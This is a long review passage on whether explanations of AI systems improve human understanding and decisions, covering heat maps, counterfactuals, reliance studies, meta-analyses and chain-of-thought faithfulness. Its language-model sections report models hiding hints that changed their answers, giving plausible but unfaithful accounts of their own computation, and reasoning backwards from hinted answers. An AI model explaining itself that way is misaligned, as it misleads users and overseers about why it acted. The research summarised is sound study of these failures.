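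Working out an explanation oneself is more worthwhile for people who will often use what they learn. An hour spent puzzling over a classifier's errors can be worthwhile for a radiologist who works with it every day, but not for a patient who sees one result. Even the radiologist may have to start again when the hospital replaces the classifier.

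## What do users do with an explanation that a system presents?

People seldom study an AI system's explanation closely. They look at a heat map or read a sentence, then make their decision. Claim 3 of the premise is that they nevertheless attend to the explanation and understand it, and claim 4 is that they then make better decisions. Experiments have found problems with both claims, but also some clear successes.

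### Comparing the explanation with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a mathematical model of how people read heat maps. In the model, a user who does not yet know how a classifier labelled a picture expects the label to be the one a person would choose. The user then compares the heat map with the explanation they would have given for each possible label, and shifts their expectation towards the label whose explanation matches best.

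The model expresses this with Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × p(e | c, x)

Here x is the picture, c is a label the classifier may have given it, and e is the heat map. The term p(c | x) is how likely the user thinks label c is before seeing the map. The last term, p(e | c, x), is how likely it is that the user would offer that map as an explanation for label c.

In one trial of the experiment, the choice was between "toaster" and "quill". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user starts out 70 per cent sure that the classifier chose "toaster", and the heat map highlights a long, thin shape. The user would probably not point to that shape to justify "toaster" (probability 0.2), but might well do so to justify "quill" (0.8). Multiplying the user's initial probability for each answer by these figures gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "toaster" and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "quill". Dividing each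 by their sum, 0.38, gives 0.37 and 0.63, so the user now thinks "quill" is more likely.

Another user, who would have justified the labels differently, could see the same map and stay with "toaster". If the model is right, an explanation's effect depends partly on the explanation the user already has in mind. Even a faithful heat map can mislead people if the classifier relied on something they associate with a different label.

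To find out what explanations people would give, the researchers had 137 people draw around the parts of each picture that mattered for a particular label. They then calculated the likelihood from how similar the classifier's heat map was to the average drawing:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

The likelihood falls as the two maps become less alike. The number λ, the only one the researchers adjusted to fit the data, determines how quickly it falls.

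Another 87 people looked at 89 photos and guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen for each. About half of them also saw heat maps. The classifier had mislabelled 59 of the photos, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes. People without heat maps guessed that it had chosen the correct label 73 per cent of the time. Heat maps improved people's guesses by about 14 percentage points on the mislabelled photos but made them slightly worse on the others. On 33 photos, people guessed less accurately with the heat map than without it.

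The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's guesses across the photos. Some of that match comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took directly from the group without heat maps. But the full model predicted the guesses better than the starting beliefs alone, so the model's comparison between maps seems to capture something about how people read them.

Guessing a classifier's label is a proxy task, a stand-in for the decision a user has to make. A radiologist, for example, sees the label beside the heat map and has to decide whether the label is correct. Someone could be good at guessing labels and still be poor at deciding when to believe them. Zana Buçinca and others warned in 2020 that results from proxy tasks can be misleading for this reason.

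### What readers add to an explanation

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people understand an AI system's behaviour much as they understand a person's, by considering what the system took to be true, what led it to that conclusion, and which outside circumstances affected the result. In one example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Dirt on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a bump threw it off course. If an explanation leaves out one of these elements, readers may supply it themselves. Someone who learns only that the car was speeding might conclude that it ignores speed limits.

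Jacovi and colleagues examined a wide range of explanation methods and found that each left out at least one element. A heat map, for instance, shows a radiologist which part of a scan influenced the classifier, but not what the classifier detected there. The radiologist may assume that it detected a tumour when it was responding to a mark left by the scanner.

This analysis did not involve any users, but Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. They recruited 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, to read explanations of a system that predicts a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). The researchers used two simple models whose workings anyone can inspect, so they could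 be certain that every explanation was faithful. The explanations therefore satisfied claim 2, and any misunderstanding had to come from how participants read them.

For each of four explanations, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation contained enough information to settle one statement but not the other.

| Explanation | What it shows | Correct answers when it settled the question |
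|---|---|---|
| Chart of two measurements | How one person's result would change if those two measurements changed | 85% |
| Bar chart | How much each measurement matters overall | 68% |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would have given this person a low-risk result | 53% |
| The model itself | The full equation or decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations could not settle. For example, the bar chart might show that BMI and insulin matter, but not whether raising them would raise or lower the predicted risk. Participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39 per cent recognized that they could not infer the answer, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three options. Those who drew an unsupported conclusion were also more confident on average than those who recognized that they could not draw one.

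The test may exaggerate the problem, because "cannot infer" was the right answer to every question of the second kind, and some people probably avoid an answer that sounds like giving up. The test also included only one such question for each explanation. Still, the two charts that people understood best were among those they most often over-interpreted, so making an explanation easier to read may not stop people from over-interpreting it.

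People also treat explanations of single cases as explanations of the whole system. In 2021 Michael Chromik and others studied people who read explanations of individual predictions from a system that predicts whether borrowers will fail to repay a loan. The readers drew conclusions from these explanations about how the system works in general. They also overestimated how well they understood the system, the same illusion of explanatory depth that people show about zippers.

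Professional training does not always prevent such mistakes. In a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, data scientists used visualization tools to examine a model that predicted people's incomes. The tools seemed to encourage them to judge the model quickly, from a superficial story about what they saw, rather than evaluate it critically.

### What people infer from counterfactuals

One example of a counterfactual explanation is that a person would have had a low predicted risk if their glucose level had been 150 and their BMI 30. These are just two changes that together would have produced a different result. Readers can easily mistake them for the two most important factors, and Xuan and colleagues tested for this error.

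In experiments published in 2023, Greta Warren, Lenart Celar, Ruth Byrne and others compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones. People used a system that predicts whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. Some read that John was over the limit because he drank many units of alcohol, and others read that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer. People found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted the system more after reading them, but both kinds improved their predictions of the system's decisions equally. In some situations, though, counterfactuals brought people's own decisions about driving closer to the system's advice.

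Readers' existing knowledge can also weaken an explanation. Byrne showed in 1989 that people are less willing to draw a conclusion from a cause when they think of another condition the conclusion depends on. Someone who reads that six drinks put John over the limit may wonder whether he had an empty stomach. That reader may then not conclude that six drinks would put the next person over the limit, and may even think the explanation is wrong because it does not mention food.

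A system could warn readers about what an explanation leaves out, but a complete list would be impractically long. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes pairing explanations so that each corrects the most likely misreading of the other. Suppose a system predicts that a man has a high risk of a heart attack, and cholesterol contributes most to the prediction. He may conclude that he has to lower his cholesterol to lower the predicted risk. A counterfactual explanation shows him that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would be enough. But on its own, the counterfactual might make him think that cholesterol hardly matters. The researchers have not yet tested these pairs on users, who would have two explanations to read instead of one.

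### Do explanations improve decisions?

To test claim 4, researchers have to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice that comes with it. If people with explained advice do better than people working alone, the advice may account for the whole improvement. The AI system alone might also have done better than the people it advised. Researchers use the term "complementary performance" for cases where a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone.

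Many early studies seemed to show that explanations help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it, whether or not they saw explanations.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
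| Judging the nutrients in meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When the AI is much more accurate than its users, they can improve just by following it more often. An explanation that makes every recommendation more convincing will then raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize bad advice.

Bansal and colleagues therefore tested advice from AI systems that were about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others received the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and some of these also received an explanation. In the review tasks, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. In the law school task, it was a short written argument. Each group had about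 100 people.

For the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and people who also saw highlighted words were right 88 per cent of the time. In all three tasks, people with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone, which is called complementary performance, and explanations added no significant benefit.

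The averages combine two opposite effects. With the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right but less accurate when it was wrong. With the book reviews, the explanation made people about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes in that task without help, and they learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have come to distrust the AI early on.

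The law school explanations may have been unusually persuasive. No program could write usable ones at the time, so the researchers adapted explanations of the right answers from a study guide. They then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style, so anyone who received bad advice also got a person's best argument for it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People then followed its uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In the beer task, 70 per cent of people who saw this version with the researchers' own highlights said that the AI's help was useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence. Yet they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw the same version with the AI's highlights, which had not improved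 accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence.

### The cost of checking

One theory is that people accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments that tested this with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some conditions it also highlighted its path to that exit. When it recommended the wrong exit, the path passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

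The highlighted path made no clear difference on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). On large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. A small maze is easy to solve, so the path saves hardly any work. A large maze takes so much effort that people without the path often just accept the recommendation, but following a coloured line is still fairly easy.

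Changing how the path looked had a similar effect. When people received written directions such as "left, up, right" instead of a line, they accepted more of the wrong answers, about as many as people with no explanation. When the line turned blue where it passed through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate of overreliance may not be zero. Still, the result suggests people reject advice when they can easily see it's wrong.

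People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one. In another experiment, people valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

These results may account for some of the failures in earlier studies. Reading an argument about a law school question, for example, can take about as much effort as working out the answer. If checking the explanation saves no effort, people may either do the task themselves or accept the AI's answer.

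Another way to make people check is to slow them down. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and others tested "cognitive forcing", which included making people wait before they could see an explanation. It reduced overreliance, but it also made people follow the AI less when it was right. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so it would be hard to persuade a hospital to buy those designs.

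### When an explanation lets people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) generalise from the mazes, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They compare the helpful cases to mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long time to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once.

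Users can also check some answers to factual questions. If a system highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted source, the user can read it and see whether the answer is correct. But suppose a system predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, and lists age and previous convictions as its main reasons. A judge can learn what influenced the prediction, but can't verify the prediction, because nobody knows yet what the defendant will do. The judge may become more confident if the reasons match their expectations, and may explain away the difference if they don't.

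Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three they also did so without the explanation. The pattern is not limited to mazes, since only one of the five successes involved mazes and the other four involved answering questions.

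This is good evidence for the theory, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, which made it easy to infer that an explanation allowed verification from the fact that it worked. As they acknowledge, verifiability is a matter of degree and can depend on the user as well as the task. A stronger test would have one group of researchers rate explanations for verifiability and another group measure their effect on decisions.

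The argument makes claim 2 less important for individual decisions. A valid path through a maze proves that an exit is correct, however the system found the path. So Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves a decision. They point to studies in which people decided no better with models that are transparent by design than with approximate explanations of opaque ones. But they accept that faithful explanations may help with other tasks, such as finding faults in a model or predicting whether it will work on new data.

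Fok and Weld also question how researchers judge reliance. Suppose an AI is right in nine cases out of ten, and a user who cannot check its answers would be right in only six without it. The user is better off following the AI, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible policy. Most measures of overreliance are outcome-graded, so they count some reasonable decisions as failures.

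### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, published in 2024 by Julian Senoner and others, reports one of the clearest successes for heat maps. In one experiment, workers at an electronics factory inspected products for defects, and in another, radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. All of them received advice from an AI system, but only some also saw a heat map. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists.

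These results deserve considerable weight because the participants were experts doing tasks that resembled their daily work. The comparison group also had AI advice, so the advice alone cannot account for the improvement. But if the AI was more accurate than the participants, some of the improvement might have come from explanations persuading them to follow its advice more often.

Verifiability may be another reason for the success. A worker who sees a red patch on an image of a circuit board can check that spot for a defect instead of searching the whole board. Fok and Weld's list includes two studies of heat maps for image classification, and they judged that the heat maps did not allow verification in either study. But heat maps may allow verification in some tasks and not others. For example, a heat map that highlights a bird's wing does not settle which species the bird is.

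Expertise matters for the same reason. A radiologist can often judge whether a shadow highlighted on a heat map is a lesion, while a patient cannot. The map is more useful to the radiologist when the AI reports a lesion, because the radiologist can look where the map points. If the AI misses a lesion, the map may not show where to look, and the radiologist would have to search the whole image to catch the mistake.

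### What the meta-analyses show

The largest synthesis of the earlier research, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found no overall benefit from explanations. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. The researchers suggested that the field put less emphasis on both and study how to divide work between people and AI.

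That advice may go too far, because the average effect of many kinds of explanation can be close to zero even if some help and others do harm, as we would expect from the maze experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

Vaccaro and colleagues did find a large effect of relative skill. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people classified images of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the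 AI.

This need not conflict with the maze experiments, in which explanations helped most when the task was hardest for people. Solving a problem and checking a solution are different skills. Someone who cannot find the way through a large maze can still see a line crossing a wall. But people who are bad at detecting fake reviews can hardly check the words an AI highlights as suspicious, because they don't know which words really are.

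Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. With little human involvement, AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that could also be compared with AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

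People gained more from using AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers report no such link when they compare the human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone. They did find one for division of labour, in which people and AI handle different parts of a task.

The new result is encouraging for claim 4, but it does not overturn the old result. The analysis excluded simple predictive models and simulated AI, so it left out the mazes and many of the systems that explainable AI researchers have traditionally studied. It also compared different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as having better AI or easier tasks. The researchers describe this part of their work as exploratory. They checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, although a second AI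 system checked more.

Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments, benefited less from AI than other participants. Much of the earlier evidence on explanations, including the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, comes from crowdworkers, who usually have less at stake than a radiologist. The maze experiments suggest that people check less carefully when little depends on the answer. Explanations may therefore work better in some workplaces than in online experiments, although a radiologist with many scans to read also has reasons to save effort.

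Even if explanations only made AI advice more persuasive, we would expect people to do better with them than when working alone. Suppose people are right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent. If an explanation convinced everyone to always agree with the AI, people's accuracy would rise to 90 per cent, but they would no longer catch any of its mistakes. To distinguish persuasion from better judgement, researchers have to measure accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, as Bansal and colleagues did.

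## Do language models that explain themselves in words close the gap?

Language models seem to supply what a fixed display such as a heat map lacks, because they can reply to almost anything a user asks. A loan officer might ask a model why it rates an applicant as risky, complain that the answer is too technical, and then ask why a high income did not outweigh a missing credit history. The model produces a new answer in ordinary language each time, which is much closer to how people explain things to one another.

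Whether such an explanation is faithful to what produced the rating is a separate question from whether the loan officer finds it plausible. A third question is whether the officer can use the exchange to test a hypothesis, such as that the system ignores income when the credit history is missing. Fluent writing mainly makes an explanation more plausible, which is a risk if the explanation is unfaithful.

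### Planting a hint

To measure faithfulness, researchers often change the input and check whether the model's stated reasons mention the change. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that an expert favours C, and this time the model answers C. The remark probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Over many questions, this gives a rate:

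faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports that cues such as a supposed expert's opinion systematically changed models' answers, but the models didn't mention these cues in the chains of thought they wrote before answering.

Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write much longer chains of thought. Yanda Chen and others tested two of them with six kinds of hint in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length was not a sign of completeness.

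Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. The models acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of the hints that relied on their tendency to agree with users.

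People who read only the final answer may learn even less. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. Young suggests that models recognize a hint's influence and then suppress it. Answers may instead leave more out simply because they are shorter, but the user misses the information either way. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that the makers of the leading models generally show users a summary instead of the full chain of thought.

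All these percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search counts a passing mention of the hint, but a judge who asks whether the model presented the hint as a reason for its answer may not.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection in its subtitle, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. People leave most causes out of their explanations too. If the expert's opinion made the model reconsider C, and the text gives the reasons it then found for C, the text is incomplete but not false. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether C is right, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model defers to experts.

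Planted hints are a kind of trap, so they might exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again to the reverse question, and give plausible reasons both times. The researchers also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions. Models that write out long reasoning did better but were still not entirely faithful.

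### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the computation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one process approximated the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly. Together they produced 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

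The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic. Its account is both plausible and unfaithful because it describes how people add. A reader has no way to notice the problem, because the answer is right and the described method would have produced it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic remarked to Scientific American that people may not really know how they do sums in their heads either.

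Some of Claude's explanations passed the same kind of inspection. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought mentioned the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step in the computation. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that they found no trace of. If they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

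Finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. The researchers also needed a few hours to understand the computation behind a prompt of a few dozen words, so ordinary users cannot check explanations this way.

A less demanding test is to remove steps from a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies it to 16 models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, 74 to 88 per cent were necessary on five of the six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions. The researchers call unnecessary steps "decorative". But one of the tasks was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. A capable model can do this without writing out any steps,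 and the steps it does write might still describe what it responded to.

### Reasons that predict what a model will do

An explanation can also be useful if it tells people what the system will do in other cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanation's gain is the increase in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the largest possible increase, much as Gajos and Mamykina scored learning. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or about 33 per cent.

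Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains of 11 to 36.5 per cent. The gains were largest for predictions about diabetes, at 42.8 per cent on average, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong.

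Most of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and for the other families it fell less. The difference was consistent, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings that other models lack. But most of the useful information seems to consist of reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer.

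Mayne and colleagues designed their test partly because hints now rarely influence the newest models. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Hints clearly still influenced the models that Young tested.

The predictors in this experiment were also language models, so the result does not show that people would benefit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) included human participants. A model's explanations of its own answers made people's predictions more accurate and also made them more confident. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

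### What readers take from a chain of thought

Even a faithful chain of thought is of little use to someone who misreads it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced later ones. To find the right answers, they deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

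Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a simple maths problem and part of a model's reasoning, with one sentence marked as the target. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences had influenced the target. They also saw how the target would have begun without the sentence that had influenced it.

Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, and neither spending longer on a question nor using AI more often was linked to better scores. Participants often agreed on how the text worked, but they were usually wrong. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of them chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct only 40 per cent of the time.

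One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have begun by considering what to find first. The earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints is an obvious candidate, but it was not the correct choice.

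This example also shows how narrow the test is. Removing the sentence changed what the model wrote next, but it may not have changed how the model solved the problem. A reader who chose wrongly could still understand why the answer is 540 metres. People scored 37.8 per cent on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9 per cent, worse than guessing, on reasoning by Qwen-3. The experiment is good evidence that people cannot trace a model's process through its text sentence by sentence, but they may still learn something from reading it.

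A more practical use of a chain of thought is to find mistakes in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, including a bare answer, a simple series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems solved in order. They inserted one error into some of the correct solutions. The 50 participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in the simple series of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also more often mistook correct reasoning for wrong, and they tended to trust the answer but be unwilling to check it.

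### An explanation can end the conversation

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how explanations affect people's reliance on a model's answers. They gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The researchers used ChatGPT to write explanations for both right and wrong answers.

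| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Would ask a follow-up question when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 26% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, much as they did in some of the experiments with older systems. The last column shows that far fewer people wanted to question Theta once they had read an explanation. This is more worrying for anyone who hopes conversation will solve the problem, because a chatbot's main advantage over a fixed display is that users can question it. People could not question Theta, so the column reports only stated intentions, but the drop is very large.

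Sources worked better, making people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. This fits the idea that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and adding an explanation removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

Some explanations contained contradictions that readers could use to reject them. Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. When the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, 70 per cent of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.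 Readers also cannot rely on contradictions to spot wrong answers, because a model that writes more coherently will produce fewer of them.

Palod and colleagues gave secondary-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, which the graduates had little chance of checking. They chose the problems so that half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

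| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The full chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The researchers conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures only partly support this. The chain of thought made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones, while the one-sided argument made them accept more of both. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of four or seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

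Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 per cent of the chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1 had written the chains of thought before answering, whereas a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards. So the explanations that participants most often found helpful were not reports of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer.

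### Chatting about a system's decisions

A language model can also explain a different system, such as a classifier that assesses loans. Designers can then limit how much the language model invents. In the first design that *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes, the language model only interprets the user's question and selects an explanation method, such as feature attribution. An ordinary program then runs that method on the classifier. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for planning software, in which language models handle a conversation about which of the user's goals conflict.

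A language model's written explanation is easier to use than a chart. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 56 people compared a language model's explanations with those of LIME, a common feature attribution method. They found the language model's explanations clearer, more efficient and easier to use, but the study did not report that they felt they understood more.

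He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether conversation improves decisions. They asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then again after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation through a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces. Two of the chats followed a script, and one of these steered people towards the features they had relied on in their first decision. The third used GPT-4, so people could ask questions in their own words.

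The researchers looked at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. The person should switch to the AI's answer if it was right, but not if it was wrong.

| Interface | Switched when the AI was right | Did not switch when the AI was wrong | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
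| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chat with a language model | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All the interfaces made people more likely to give up a correct decision when the AI disagreed, and the language model had the strongest effect. Its users gave up their correct decisions in nearly nine out of ten such cases. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people who relied more on the AI benefited more from its good advice but were also misled more often by its bad advice.

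The language model did not improve people's understanding either. Participants named the three features that mattered most to their decision, and He and colleagues compared these with the features that most influenced the AI. The match was significantly worse for people who chatted with the language model than for any other group with explanations. They also spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes, compared with 34 for those who used the dashboard. The researchers suspect that smooth conversation strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth and so led people to rely on the AI too much.

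The language model drew on the same five methods as the dashboard, so people's mistakes probably did not come from a less faithful source, although the model may have misstated some results. The researchers added this group after registering their plans for the others, so the comparison is more exploratory. GPT-4 is also old by now, and a better model might describe the results more accurately, but it might also be more persuasive.

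### Asking again and running it again

A conversation lets users test a hypothesis about a system when the replies come from running that system. Suppose the loan officer asks whether the system would have approved the applicant with a longer credit history. If a program changes the credit history and runs the system again, the officer sees what the system does. If a language model instead answers from general knowledge and the conversation so far, the officer gets another claim, as open to doubt as the first.

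An example from Mayne and colleagues shows the difference. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The reason is plausible, and if a user had asked for more detail, the model could probably have defended the principle at length. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

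Anyone who uses a chatbot can try something similar by changing one detail of a question and asking it in a new conversation. This works best when repeated several times, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that even someone who knew the model Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 77.8 per cent. Rerunning a system is sometimes impractical, such as when an agent has spent hours on a task.

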